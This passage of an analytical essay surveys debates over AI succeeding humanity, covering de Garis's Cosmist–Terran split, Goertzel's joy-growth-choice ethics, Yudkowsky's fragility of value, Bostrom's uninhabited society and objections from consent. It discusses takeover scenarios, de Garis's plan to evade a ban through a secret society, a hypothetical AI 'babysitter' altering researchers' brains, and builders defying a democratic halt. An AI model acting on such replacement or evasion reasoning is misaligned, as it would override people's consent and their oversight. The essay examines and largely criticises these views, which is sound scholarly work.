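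The votes don't rule out his first suspicion. If 100 people each tossed a coin, the number of heads would fall between 40 and 60, the range he reports, about 96 percent of the time. A more frightening talk wouldn't shift random votes either. He gives no audience sizes or individual counts, so the suspicion can't be checked.

There are other reasons not to make much of the votes. The voters had chosen to attend a talk on godlike machines, and they had just heard the case from a Cosmist who admits that he picked the names of the two camps to favour his own side. Voting for artilects in a lecture hall also has no consequences for the voter. De Garis himself expected most people to side with the Terrans in the end, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that an even split will make the war more bitter.

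Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret, because the question mentions a risk without specifying its size. A listener who puts the chance of extermination at one in a million can vote yes, and so can one who expects extermination and doesn't much mind. The vote therefore can't separate disagreement about how likely extermination is from disagreement about how bad it would be. Later polls of AGI researchers at least included questions about probabilities.

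### How de Garis chose a side

For about ten years, de Garis presented both cases without taking a side. Friends told him it was hypocritical to expect humanity to choose when he wouldn't, and he thought they had a point, so he chose the Cosmists. He describes the choice mostly in terms of awe. The more he thought about what artilects could become, the more he felt that "NOT building the artilects would be an even greater tragedy" than the deaths they might cause.

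De Garis was uncomfortable with his Cosmist views. He had a recurring nightmare in which artilects killed his descendants. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he asked himself in the book whether he was a monster too. He wrote, "So publicly I'm Terran" and "Privately I'm Cosmist." He took the Terran side in public because he was trying to raise the alarm. He thought a complete Cosmist would have kept quiet about the danger and continued the work.

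He also had more ordinary reasons for not stopping. In 2001 he believed that machines of nearly human intelligence were decades away and that, until then, robots would free people from boring and dangerous jobs. He thought others would build an artificial brain if he failed to. He wanted the debate to begin early so that humanity could still stop the Cosmists if most people wanted to.

De Garis went further than a cautious researcher would when he wrote that his "true goal" was for at least a portion of humanity to go Cosmist and succeed in building artilects. When he imagined himself as a Cosmist leader facing a worldwide ban, he planned to form a secret society to get around it. It is not clear how he would reconcile this with letting humanity decide. He expected to die peacefully in the 2030s, before humanity had to make that decision.

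De Garis's position is an unusual kind of value dispute. He takes the danger seriously and calls human extinction the worst calamity in history, but he thinks a future without artilects would be worse. Bostrom's scheme also counts it as a catastrophe if humanity never becomes posthuman, but de Garis's Cosmists would sacrifice everyone now alive to avoid that if they had to.

This makes him the hardest person to explain for anyone who assumes that people build AGI because they expect it to go well. At the second AGI conference, he debated J. Storrs Hall, the president of the Foresight Institute, who argued that AI would create a utopia. According to IEET's *Debate on AGI* (2009), de Garis argued that godlike machines would be catastrophic for humanity. More evidence of danger would probably not have changed his mind, since he had already accepted it. It would be better to ask him why an artilect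 should be worth a trillion trillion people.

### The 2026 interview and debate

*Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012) introduced de Garis as a past director of the Artificial Brain Lab at Xiamen, so he had left that post by 2012. In a 90-minute interview posted in June 2026, he was impressed by current AI systems, which he treats almost as intellectual companions. In 2001 he had predicted that people would form relationships with conversational computers, and that the public would grow alarmed as the machines improved. He doubted that humans could guarantee long-term control over machines that keep improving themselves. The summary in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* describes him as someone who "personally remains torn", so he evidently still has doubts about the side he chose twenty-five years earlier.

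The same year, he debated Goertzel at an online Future Day event, moderated by Adam Ford, on whether an artilect war is inevitable and whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds* (2026) also lists a version of the Cyborgs' question, whether people should join the machines if they can't beat them. Later in the debate, de Garis discussed what happens when AI becomes super-powerful, and Goertzel discussed whether a superintelligence would be indifferent or compassionate toward humans.

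That last question matters more for Goertzel's Cosmism than for de Garis's, because an indifferent superintelligence might not let people choose to stay human.

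## A Cosmist Manifesto, 2010

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) first considered an ethics that did not include choice as a value, and concluded that a universe governed by it would probably not include the human race. He then added choice, which brought him very close to the Cosmism of *A Cosmist Manifesto* six years later.

Ben Goertzel borrowed the word "transcension" from the novelist Damien Broderick for the point at which technology changes the basic nature of life and mind. He preferred it to "Singularity", the usual name for an explosively fast change, because transcension could be slow. He thought humanity's time as "Kings of the Earth" was almost inevitably ending, and he wanted to work out what would make the world after that good.

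### Happiness, then growth, then choice

Goertzel first considered maximising total happiness in the universe. This could lead to what he called the "universal orgasm", a single wave of bliss in which minds, life and humanity have all disappeared. To rule that out, he added a second goal, growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Nobody can always maximise both, so in practice he would maximise a weighted average.

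He called this principle Joyous Growth. He thought humans were far from maximally happy and wrote that "we are basically begging to be transcended". He acknowledged that an AI following the principle could painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones.

He added choice to discourage this. Under Voluntary Joyous Growth, sentient beings may choose their own destiny, even if they choose unhappiness or stagnation. He gave no formula, but the idea amounts to ranking futures by

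a × joy + b × growth + c × choice,

where a, b and c are weights. An AI that had a better use for the matter in our bodies would have to take our wishes into account, but they could still lose. Where two beings' wishes conflict, Goertzel sides with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe.

Goertzel considered putting choice first, so that joy and growth would matter only for settling conflicts. He saw a weakness in this: everyone might choose to spend eternity alone in a video game, unhappy and never developing, and the principle would give no reason to object. He also described a principle that would keep humanity going even if every human wanted to become something else, but he knew of no serious transhumanist who held it.

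Goertzel wanted principles this broad partly because he distrusted majority opinion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute researcher behind Friendly AI, hoped to give machines "humaneness", roughly what humans wish they were. Goertzel objected that most people consider belief in God a good part of human nature, while he thought it did mostly harm. He also pointed out that most people had once accepted slavery.

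He also doubted that humaneness would last. An AGI that repeatedly rewrites itself may lose some of its goals, and he suspected that "Don't kill humans" is too specific to survive many rewrites. He thought a more abstract principle had a better chance, and he hoped to test this on simple self-modifying systems. But he expected joy, growth and choice to start out grounded in human feelings and gain other groundings later, so even if these principles survived, a machine could end up pursuing something it called joy that no human would recognise.

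Goertzel's list of values does not include preserving what already exists. When Philip Sutton, who read an early draft, pointed this out, Goertzel answered that he was attached to his family, his pets and his Jimi Hendrix CDs but saw no intrinsic value in maintaining the past. He would choose growth even if the universe filled up and new patterns could appear only at the expense of old ones that somebody loved.

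Goertzel went furthest in a passage on the "Tao of Speciecide", in which a species recognises that its time has come and ends itself gracefully. He admitted that he was being deliberately outrageous and wrote that "in practical terms I would never act against my own species". But he also wrote that he didn't know whether humanity's survival was best in a general sense. His loyalty to humans was a personal attachment that his ethics did not require others to share.

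### What the three values mean in the book

Goertzel drafted the Manifesto as a series of blog posts in 2009, and Humanity+ Press published it in 2010. He presents Cosmism as a choice, since nobody can prove a system of values. In *Some Cosmist Principles*, an extract that the IEET published in January 2010, Goertzel (2010) names joy, growth and choice as goals for oneself, other sentient beings and the cosmos.

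Goertzel defines growth as the creation of new patterns out of old ones. A pattern, for him, is a representation of something as something simpler, in the way that "keep doubling" represents 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Growth requires the old patterns to expand and improve, so novelty alone is not enough. A library that replaced all its books every year would grow very little, even though its books were new.

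Goertzel defines joy as the feeling of increasing unity. He took this from a psychologist named Paulhan, who had written about a century earlier that happiness is the feeling of increasing order. On this view, a mind looks for a pattern in its experience and feels joy when the pattern appears. Smoking crack also produces a rush of unity, but by shutting down much of the mind, so Goertzel ranks it below joys that involve the whole person. Since joy comes from an increase, it fades when nothing changes, as with lottery winners, who are ecstatic for a while and then mostly no happier than other people. A perfect but unchanging world would therefore be a poor one by his standards, even for people who enjoyed it at first.

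Choice is the most complicated of the three. Goertzel does not believe in a will independent of physical causes. He thinks an action is a person's own when it depends closely on what is going on inside them, and they can make sense of it and identify with it. He also says that a cosmos could contain joy and growth without any individuals, but that choice requires individual minds. Most of the protection Cosmism offers particular people therefore comes from the value it places on choice.

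Growth is hard to measure on these definitions. Goertzel holds that whether something is a pattern depends on the mind perceiving it, because minds differ in what they find simple. A posthuman might see rich patterns where a human saw noise, and might see only a few repeated habits in a human city. Anyone comparing a human world with a posthuman one has to decide whose perception counts, and Goertzel does not say how.

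### Selves that change without dying

Like Moravec, Goertzel thinks a person is a pattern, but he describes the self as only one habitual pattern among the many that make up a mind. He thinks people habitually mistake this part for the whole. Children and books carry many of a mind's patterns forward after death, but not the self, and he thinks this is why some people want to live forever and are not satisfied with being remembered.

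If the self is only a habit, it can change a great deal without anyone dying. Goertzel imagines living for a billion years and changing by 1 percent each year. If each year's change affected a random hundredth of what was there, the share of the original left after a thousand years would be

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one part in 23,000. He asks in what sense the result would still be "me". His answer is that continuity is enough. The mind has to change smoothly, and at each stage it has to feel that it is preserving itself. If it changes too fast to feel this, then one mind has died and another has been born "in the same vehicle".

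Goertzel finds the idea of uploading a brain one neuron at a time reassuring because the new patterns grow out of the old ones. He is less impressed by the idea of building a copy of someone from their writings and videos, since the copy replaces the old patterns. He also notes that minds might evolve faster if they gave up continuity, and he would let each mind decide whether to do so.

The argument makes voluntary transformation look like a longer version of growing up. Sudden replacement is still a loss by Goertzel's own standards, since he writes that without continuity "selves don't grow, they vanish and are replaced". Even gradual change has a weak point, because someone could happily agree to every 1 percent step without ever choosing the overall result, and end up as something they would have refused to become if asked at the start.

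### The Ten Cosmist Convictions and their readers

The convictions began as a post by Giulio Prisco to the mailing list of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group of futurists, and Goertzel edited and extended them. They are that humans will merge with technology, develop sentient AI and uploading, travel to the stars, and build virtual worlds that minds can live in. They also include the beliefs that intelligent life will steer the evolution of the cosmos and that people will eventually resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future". The convictions also describe abundance for every mind that wants it, and some new system to stop the creation of minds from exhausting the universe's resources.

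The list uses the word "will" throughout, and Prisco added a note to keep readers from taking it as a claim of inevitability. He explained that "will" expressed intention, meaning that the Cosmists wanted to do these things, were confident that they could, and would try as hard as possible. This makes the convictions closer to promises than to predictions, and easier to argue with, since people can change their plans. It also weakens the statement that some of us will continue to be human because, if that is also a promise, it depends on the people who made it still having the power to keep it.

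Prisco (2010), in *Book Review*, wrote of the finished Manifesto that "there is not one word that I disagree with". He had resigned from the board of the World Transhumanist Association in 2008 because he found it too moderate, and he was glad that its successor, Humanity+, had published something so radical. Goertzel was careful to say that Cosmism was not a religion, but Prisco wanted to go a little further and call it a "meta-religion", a loose framework compatible with many existing faiths. Prisco had helped to shape the book and Goertzel quotes him in it, so his praise is not independent evidence of how well it persuaded people. His enthusiasm lasted, however. Cannon (2019) recounts that Prisco founded the Turing Church, a minimal "cosmic religion" partly inspired by Cosmism. Prisco (2015), in *Minimalist, Open, Extensible Cosmism*, told a meeting in New York that post-biological humans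 might one day join very advanced civilisations among the stars.

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, was friendly but more guarded. In *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism*, Cannon (2010) went through the convictions one at a time and agreed with most of them. He thought humans would keep merging with technology "barring global catastrophe", a condition the original did not include. He also expected new kinds of scarcity to replace the old ones and warned that complacency would never be justified. Mormon tradition includes a prophecy of a paradise on Earth that may end in a time of unequalled evil.

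Some later critics were hostile. In IEET's *Transhumanism's Dark Side*, Benjamin Abbott objected to Prisco's picture of Cosmists as inevitably nice people. Émile Torres groups Cosmism with several other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. According to Sirius in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres thinks these movements trivialise the suffering of living people by giving more importance to trillions of possible posthumans. This is partly fair to Goertzel. He gives living people's choices a weight of their own, but that weight is fixed, so an unlimited number of future minds could outweigh a few billion living people.

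### Why Goertzel thought hurrying might be ethical

Just before the chapter on extinction, Goertzel asks whether people should put the survival of the species ahead of risky new technologies. He concedes that if the world were peaceful and well organised, with a benevolent committee deciding which technologies to develop and how fast, it would almost surely make sense to proceed very differently. But many groups are working without coordination, and some want military dominance. He therefore sees a strong, though not unanswerable, case for developing the beneficial forms of these technologies quickly, before someone else develops the destructive ones.

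Goertzel considers human extinction a disaster and recommends building AGI quickly to avoid it. This advice is good only if well-meaning builders are safer than their rivals and don't help those rivals. His own project, OpenCog, makes the second condition doubtful because it was open source, so a military laboratory could use whatever his team discovered.

In its extreme form, the argument is that humans are too ethically unreliable to handle what they are inventing and should quickly build a benevolent AGI to manage it for them. Goertzel calls this AGI an "AI babysitter" and leaves open whether to build one. In 2004 he had described a similar machine, which he called AI Big Brother and Singularity Steward. It would be somewhat smarter than people, have no desire to improve itself, and watch for dangerous research. In extreme cases it might alter the brains of rebellious AGI researchers.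 Goertzel disliked the idea but thought it might be the best option if experiments with simpler systems showed that self-improving AI was too dangerous.

The difficulty is that unreliable humans would have to build the machine babysitter. In 2004, Goertzel wrote that some power bloc would most likely create such a machine for its own purposes. He could only hope that reformed institutions, or a small group with good intentions, would build it instead.

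The Manifesto is more exuberant than cautious about superhuman AGI. Goertzel argues that helping to create minds humans can't understand has intrinsic value, just as helping other people does. He acknowledges the risks, wants designers to have proper values in mind, and writes, "Bring it on!" He assessed the danger more fully in an essay that October.

### Does Cosmism advocate human extinction?

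In April 2010, Ed Porter, who had been to two AGI conferences, told Goertzel in a comment on the blog draft of *What Is Cosmism?* that he liked the optimism but wanted more about the dangers. If Hitler had killed everyone who wasn't German and replaced them with an equal number of Germans, Porter wrote, there would have been no net loss of intelligence or consciousness. He asked whether a Cosmist would fiercely oppose killing on that scale if machine minds replaced the dead.

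Goertzel devotes a chapter to whether Cosmism advocates human extinction, and says it does not. He says that joy, growth and choice could all exist without humans, but that the existence of humans doesn't contradict them, and that forcibly abolishing humans would be "a rather strong violation of the value of choice". He wants humans to intentionally transform themselves into something more joyful. In his view, anyone may remain a "legacy human" as long as they don't diminish the joy, growth and choice of others, though he expects that some balancing will always be needed.

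Goertzel considers a forced choice between "a static, depressing, fascist world dominated by humans" and a joyful, growing and free world without them. He says a Cosmist would obviously choose the second. In his view, humans matter as sentient beings and complex systems of patterns, but they are not uniquely important. If humanity's survival "violently contradicted higher, broader values", he writes, "the values would win".

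Of these statements, only the judgement that humans are not uniquely important holds whatever happens. The rule against forcing people to change is less firm than it sounds, because it comes from the value of choice, which Goertzel weighs against the other two values. So he answers Porter that such a killing would be very bad, but he has no principle that makes it wrong in every case.

The remark about the values winning ranks two outcomes in case they ever conflict, but it isn't a call to bring that conflict about. It also leaves open whether a Cosmist would only judge the world without humans to be better or would also help create it. Goertzel's promise never to act against his own species suggests that he wouldn't help, but another Cosmist might.

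Goertzel then predicts that the conflict is extremely unlikely ever to arise, because humans will be too weak, compared with the minds they create, to disturb the joy of the universe even if they want to. This argument is plausible, though incomplete. Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so posthumans who left the planet alone would give up only a tiny share of their resources.

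The same sacrifice looks much larger as a total. About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach Earth, and a human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. If posthuman minds needed the same, Earth's sunlight could run

1.7 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 20 ≈ 8.5 × 10¹⁵

of them, or about a million for every person alive. A Cosmist who looked at proportions would see no violent contradiction here, and one who added up minds might see a huge one. Human weakness doesn't help with this, since posthumans could want the sunlight however harmless we were. It would only make us easier to remove.

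Goertzel also says that any permanent guarantee of human welfare will be "bloody hard to come by". He thinks it is more feasible to nearly guarantee a peaceful "controlled ascent" for people who want to expand their minds gradually. People who use their right to stay human are therefore offered less assurance than those who agree to stop being human.

Someone had asked Goertzel whether he would end his work if he knew that developing AI would directly harm a massive number of people. He answered that a path to AGI that required massive destruction would probably be a poor one, and that a better one could be found. He calls this method "obsolete the dilemma". Instead of deciding whether it is right to eat animals, for example, people can learn to grow steaks in a laboratory. This is good advice for an engineer who has time to look for alternatives, but the questioner wanted to know what Goertzel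 would do if there weren't any. The method also works best when a new technology removes an old moral problem, whereas the problem here is whether to build the new technology.

### A fairer comparison

The choice between the fascist human world and the joyful posthuman one is loaded, because the worlds differ in everything that a decent person cares about. Someone can choose the posthuman world and still care a great deal about human survival. Suppose the fascist world scores 5 for joy, growth and choice together, and the posthuman world scores 90. A person who adds 50 points to any world with humans in it still prefers the posthuman world, by 90 to 55, and so agrees with the Cosmist.

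Now suppose the human world is a good one that scores 60. The Cosmist still chooses the posthuman world, 90 to 60, but the other person now prefers the human world, 110 to 90. The disagreement appears only in this second comparison, which Goertzel did not include in the chapter.

Goertzel had already described a suitable human world in 2004. Under a well-designed steward, he wrote, Earth could become a set of small city-states where like-minded people lived as they pleased, free from want and attack. Growth could be spectacular in safe directions such as mathematics, music and art. He called this potentially a human utopia. A reader who would readily give up the fascist world might well hesitate to give up this one.

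The limit on legacy humans raises a similar problem, because somebody has to judge when they are diminishing the joy, growth and choice of others. Suppose a few thousand people want to keep farming a valley that posthumans want to turn into computing machinery. Under Goertzel's 2004 rule for conflicts, the side whose choice produces more happiness and growth should win. Posthumans are, by assumption, capable of far more of both, so they would win this dispute and nearly every other one. The right to stay human would then protect people only on land that posthumans didn't want. The judges would also probably be posthumans, since humans couldn't enforce a ruling against them.

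A firm boundary would protect the farmers better. Posthumans could agree in advance that Earth belongs to legacy humans, even if they could put it to other uses. In 2004 Goertzel discussed a version of his plan that would make every possible effort to let people go on living on Earth as they do now. But he recommended it mainly because it would be easier to sell to the public, and he doubted anyone could guarantee it.

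### If most people voted to stop

Goertzel forecasts that humans will be too weak to get in the way once posthuman minds exist, but before then humans could prevent the whole posthuman future. Suppose that every country holds an honest referendum and 70 percent of voters want to halt work on AGI. Inspections are effective, nobody persecutes the losing side, and art, medicine and the rest of science carry on. This world is neither static nor fascist. Should a Cosmist builder obey the vote?

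Whether respect for choice favours obeying a halt depends on whose choices count. Among people now alive, it does, because 70 percent get their way under a halt and 30 percent don't. If the builder also counts the minds that AGI would bring into existence, they could outnumber the voters many times over, and presumably they would be glad to exist. Goertzel's belief that creating minds is intrinsically valuable lends some support to counting them. But a mind that never exists has no wishes to frustrate. If the voters wronged such minds by choosing a halt, then every couple who decided not to have a child would also be wronging someone.

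The rule about not diminishing the choices of others doesn't help much either. The voters restrict the builders and anyone who hoped to become posthuman with AGI's help. But the builders would expose the voters to a danger they have refused, with no guarantee that they could stay human.

Joy and growth seem to favour defying the vote, and they probably do if the halt is permanent. A temporary halt is different. Suppose that the posthuman future would last a billion years at a steady level of joy and growth. A 50-year delay would give up

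50 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.00000005

of it, or one part in 20 million. If those 50 years of safety research raised the chance of a good outcome by more than that, the delay would increase the total joy and growth to expect. A Cosmist could reply that about 60 million people die every year, so 50 years would mean some 3 billion deaths, many of which AGI might have prevented. That is a serious cost. It is a smaller one, though, for anybody who believes the Ten Convictions, according to which people will eventually resurrect the dead.

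The vote also weakens Goertzel's reason for hurrying. He wanted good builders to move fast because the world was disorganised and others would build something worse. A world that can hold such a referendum and enforce the result looks much more like the well-organised one in which he agreed a different approach would make sense. His argument would be strong again if the inspections failed or a large country refused to take part.

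In 2004 Goertzel discussed what to do about people who wanted a guarantee that nobody could give. The builders could lie to them, persuade them that the risk was worth taking, or launch the Transcension against their will. He thought persuasion was the most ethical option, and he was hopeful because people had eventually accepted nearly every earlier technology. He also opposed letting one person or a tiny research team decide. So he would most likely have respected the vote and kept arguing. De Garis expects a dispute like this to end in war, but Goertzel disagreed in a comment under *What Is Cosmism?*.

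One reader, commenting on *Cosmism as Old-Style Philosophy* (2009), another of the draft chapters, wanted every man, woman and child, not just a majority, to be an equally willing participant in the new world. That would give each person on Earth a veto, which is impractical, but it takes consent more seriously than the 2004 rule for conflicts does. Under that rule, the builders should go ahead if their choice leads to more happiness and growth, whether the vote against them is 70 percent or 99 percent.

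Persuasion might also fail, and the majority might keep its ban on AGI for centuries in a happy and inventive human world. Joy and growth would then favour breaking the ban, while the choices of everyone who supported it would favour keeping it. A Cosmist could decide only by knowing how much weight to give to choice, which Goertzel never specified. At the end of the 2004 essay he voted for Voluntary Joyous Growth, but he admitted that he was also strongly inclined toward two other versions, one that puts choice first and one that leaves it out.

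## The reply that a successor could be worthless

The weight a Cosmist gives to choice matters only if the posthuman world has some joy and growth to weigh against it. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such a world probably wouldn't have them. He wrote that any future not shaped by goals reliably inherited from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth".

The essay replies to people in the value dispute, who think that machines may well replace us and that this wouldn't be so bad. Yudkowsky didn't accuse them of disloyalty to their species. As a child he had read the same science fiction, in which villains enslave aliens for looking different, and he was happy to imagine a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could never share. He thought the future would look like that if things went right, but he didn't think it would happen by itself.

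### Why a short list of values may not be enough

Yudkowsky starts from the claim that a good future depends on many values at once. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people seem to want for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. *Complexity of value*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, says that nobody could encode that list in one page of computer code. Proving this would require an agreed theory of what ethics is, which nobody has, but the items don't look like versions of one another.

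Goertzel used "universal orgasm" to warn against making happiness the only goal. The LessWrong Wiki's older entry *Complexity of value* has almost the same example, in which a badly built AGI turns us into blobs of perpetual orgasm.

In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) took the argument to the AGI researchers' own conference. He replied to people who propose a simple goal for a superintelligence, and to people who think it wrong to constrain our creations at all. One simple goal came from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had suggested ten years earlier that machines learn to recognise happiness in human faces and voices and then work to produce it. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful machine could achieve this goal by filling space with microscopic smiling faces. The title of the longer version, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*,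 summarises its argument.

At the end of the 2009 essay, Yudkowsky described the future he wanted, in which sentient beings enjoy varied experiences, learn, discover and choose freely. His description is very close to the Cosmist values of joy, growth and choice, so a Cosmist can't easily dismiss his standard as narrowly human. But he thought those short words stood for a great deal of detail, and a machine could get any of it wrong.

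### How one missing value can empty the rest

Yudkowsky argues that a mind with 99 percent of human values could make a world much less than 99 percent as good. His main example is a mind that lacks only boredom, the human dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that enjoys the feeling of having helped a friend but doesn't care whether it has helped anyone. A third mind makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure such a mind was possible.

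It is easy to see how a machine could end up repeating itself. Suppose it wants the best possible dinner every night and will exist for a billion nights. It could spend 10,000 nights trying recipes and then cook the winner for the rest, so new dishes would take up

10,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.001 percent

of its life. Humans go on wanting novelty after it has stopped being useful, because evolution happened to give us a taste for it.

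Whether the repeated experience is worthless depends on how values combine. Goertzel's principle amounted to a weighted sum. With equal weights, a world that scores 9 out of 10 for joy, 0 for growth and 9 for choice totals 18 out of 30. Yudkowsky's examples suggest something closer to multiplication, which gives 9 × 0 × 9 = 0. Goertzel defines joy as a feeling of increasing unity, which should fade when nothing changes, and that would lower his total. But a mind that forgot each replay could have the feeling again each time, and a Cosmist would have to assign that some value.

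The examples are persuasive evidence that the loss would be huge, but weaker evidence that it would be total. A universe with one wonderful moment, endlessly repeated, still seems better than a universe of rocks. Yudkowsky also said that losing a single value would be fatal only in some cases. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list, and he thought we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just those.

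### Why intelligence might not supply what is missing

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would notice it was wasting eternity only if it had a standard by which to call this a waste. His usual example is a paperclip maximiser, a machine that always takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips. It could fully understand that humans find paperclips pointless, but this would give it no reason to stop making them.

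*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, contrasts Yudkowsky's kind of assumption with Kantian traditions, in which more rational beings understand morality better and are better able to act on it. *Against Coercion* (2026) develops the hopeful view that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, an AI that is a genuine moral agent could discover and adopt them, whatever its designers wanted. It might also come to share values that evolved in humans.

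The best hope for anyone who would welcome an unplanned successor is probably that moral truths exist and that a machine that knows them will care about them. But knowing them may not be enough, since some people seem to know that cruelty is wrong and are cruel anyway.

Curiosity may look like an easier case, because any intelligent machine has to explore. The dinner example assumes that exploring soon stops being useful. In a universe as complicated as ours, it could stay useful for a very long time, especially if rivals kept making discoveries. This is a fair objection to the picture of one moment replayed forever, but it doesn't show that anybody would enjoy the exploring.

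Some invented numbers show how much depends on where the machine comes from. Suppose a worthwhile successor needs sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and an unplanned machine has an even chance of acquiring each. If these chances are independent, it acquires all three with a probability of

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

The components of human value may not be independent, since a machine that learned from human writing, or began as a copy of a human brain, might acquire them together. Yudkowsky's claim that a dull future has a "very high probability" is much more convincing if the successor is a mind drawn at random from all possible minds than if it is one of Moravec's uploads. Goertzel denied that human value was fragile in this way.

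Even odds of one in eight would be bad news for the builder who counted replacement as a loss of only 0.02. If the other seven cases are total losses, her loss from replacement becomes

0.125 × 0.02 + 0.875 × 1 ≈ 0.88.

She gave replacement a 50 percent chance, so her expected loss rises from 0.01 to about 0.44. She could keep all her values, including her indifference to biology, and still have to stop building.

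### A rich society with nobody in it

Competition could produce a worthless successor even if nobody built a badly designed superintelligence. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) begins with people who have uploaded themselves and made many copies. Engineers learn to separate a mind's skills into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload with accounts to do buys time on an arithmetic module instead of doing the sums itself. Later it hires modules to choose its words and run its life. Uploads that still do these things for themselves are less efficient and slowly fall behind.

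Eventually the economy may consist of combinations of modules that are much cleverer than any human but not conscious. Bostrom compares them to companies, which behave in complicated ways but presumably feel nothing beyond what their staff feel. He calls the result "an uninhabited society", and in *Superintelligence* (2014) he called it a Disneyland without children. He objects because nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth, not because machines would replace biological humans. He sees no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon.

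Moravec had also expected competition to shape the machines' minds, and he was content with that. Bostrom gives reasons for more concern. People who cared only about spreading their genes would donate as much as they could to sperm and egg banks, and most people don't. Humans can pursue other interests because they reproduce slowly and the economy has grown faster than the population. An upload could copy itself almost instantly. If the number doubled every day, one upload would become about a billion in a month. Their average income would fall until they could barely afford to run, and any that spent time on music or jokes would be at a disadvantage.

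Evolution sometimes rewards extravagance. A peacock's tail, for example, shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it. Bostrom doubts that art or play would survive among machines as the same kind of signal. Peacocks are trying to attract mates, which uploads needn't do, and a machine could let an auditor inspect its mind instead, much as professional lenders already pay more attention to a borrower's bank statements than to a Rolex.

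Bostrom doesn't claim that any of this will happen, only that we can learn little from evolution's past about where it will go next. He also has an answer to Jürgen Schmidhuber's claim that survivors define the good. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but that would not make the outcome good.

His remedy is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that still enjoy their lives. Anyone who wants posthuman minds to be happy may therefore have to accept a lot of control over how those minds develop, which is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's enthusiasm for free growth.

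### If everything is a little conscious

Goertzel has a partial answer to Bostrom, because the Manifesto accepts panpsychism, the view that everything has at least a trace of experience, which would mean that no civilisation could be without it. Other views leave more room for Bostrom's worry. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explains in *New Paper in Draft* (2026), a post about work with Jeremy Pober, that biologicists think consciousness depends on biological details, while functionalists think the right organisation is enough. If the biologicists are right, a whole civilisation of silicon machines could lack experience.

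But traces of experience in the parts don't have to add up to a mind. Every person in a stadium is conscious, but hardly anyone concludes that the crowd has a mind of its own. Bostrom's society of modules could be like the crowd, except that each module would have no more experience than a pebble. Turning pebbles into computers would then gain nothing, because the pebbles already have that much experience.

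Successors could also be conscious without feeling joy. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, fully conscious workers spend their lives on repetitive drudgery that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. The mind that replays one experience forever is conscious too. A panpsychist can plausibly reply that richer patterns bring richer experience, but then the successors' worth depends on which patterns they contain, and competition or a careless designer could produce the wrong ones.

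### People who don't want to be replaced

Even if the successors turn out to be happy, curious and kind, the people they displace may still have a complaint. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if people suffer or die before their time. What Torres calls an equivalence view says that nothing else about extinction is bad. It holds that killing everyone would be the worst possible catastrophe, but that extinction would not be wrong if everyone freely decided not to have children. On a further-loss view, the absence of humans is also bad, because of everything they would have done and enjoyed.

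A good successor could make up for much of the further loss, but not for the killing, because the people who died would not be the ones who benefited.

Someone who simply adds up happy lives might disagree. Torres cites an estimate that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. As a share of that total, the 8 billion people alive today come to

8 × 10⁹ ÷ 10⁵⁸ = 8 × 10⁻⁴⁹,

so killing them all would be worthwhile for an absurdly small improvement in the successors' prospects. The objection from consent is that nobody may make this trade with other people's lives, however large the total. It applies to de Garis's gamble and to Moravec's takeover. It doesn't apply to people who choose to upload themselves.

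Nina Panickssery's objection applies even to successors that have value. In her 2025 post *Why I am not a successionist*, she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans, but she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder, happier people could replace them. She would accept very gradual change if each generation came from the last and endorsed it, as when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimps farm llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over.

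One commenter replied that they work hard to suppress the desire to hurt opponents, even though it is hardwired too. This shows that biology alone can't justify a preference. But the desire to hurt opponents is bad because acting on it harms them, while wanting one's descendants to exist usually harms nobody.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, gives attachment better support. He thinks that valuing something is closely tied to wanting it to last. It would be odd to love friendship, singing and jokes and not mind at all if they stopped. Goertzel, who saw no intrinsic value in keeping the past, could answer that the successors might still sing, but people love particular singers as well as singing.

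We can't conclude from our attachment to humanity that the successors' world would be worse than ours. Panickssery wouldn't expect a stranger to prefer her family to the stranger's own, and she doesn't say that an impartial observer should prefer humans. But she expects most people to want their descendants to exist, and if she is right, AGI builders have a strong reason not to decide for them whether humanity is replaced.

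### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that we should overcome this attachment. He thinks humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can build artificial creatures with much better lives. He assumes that designers will be able to give these creatures any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, love and artistic insight, and will find it fairly easy to leave out human vices such as cruelty.

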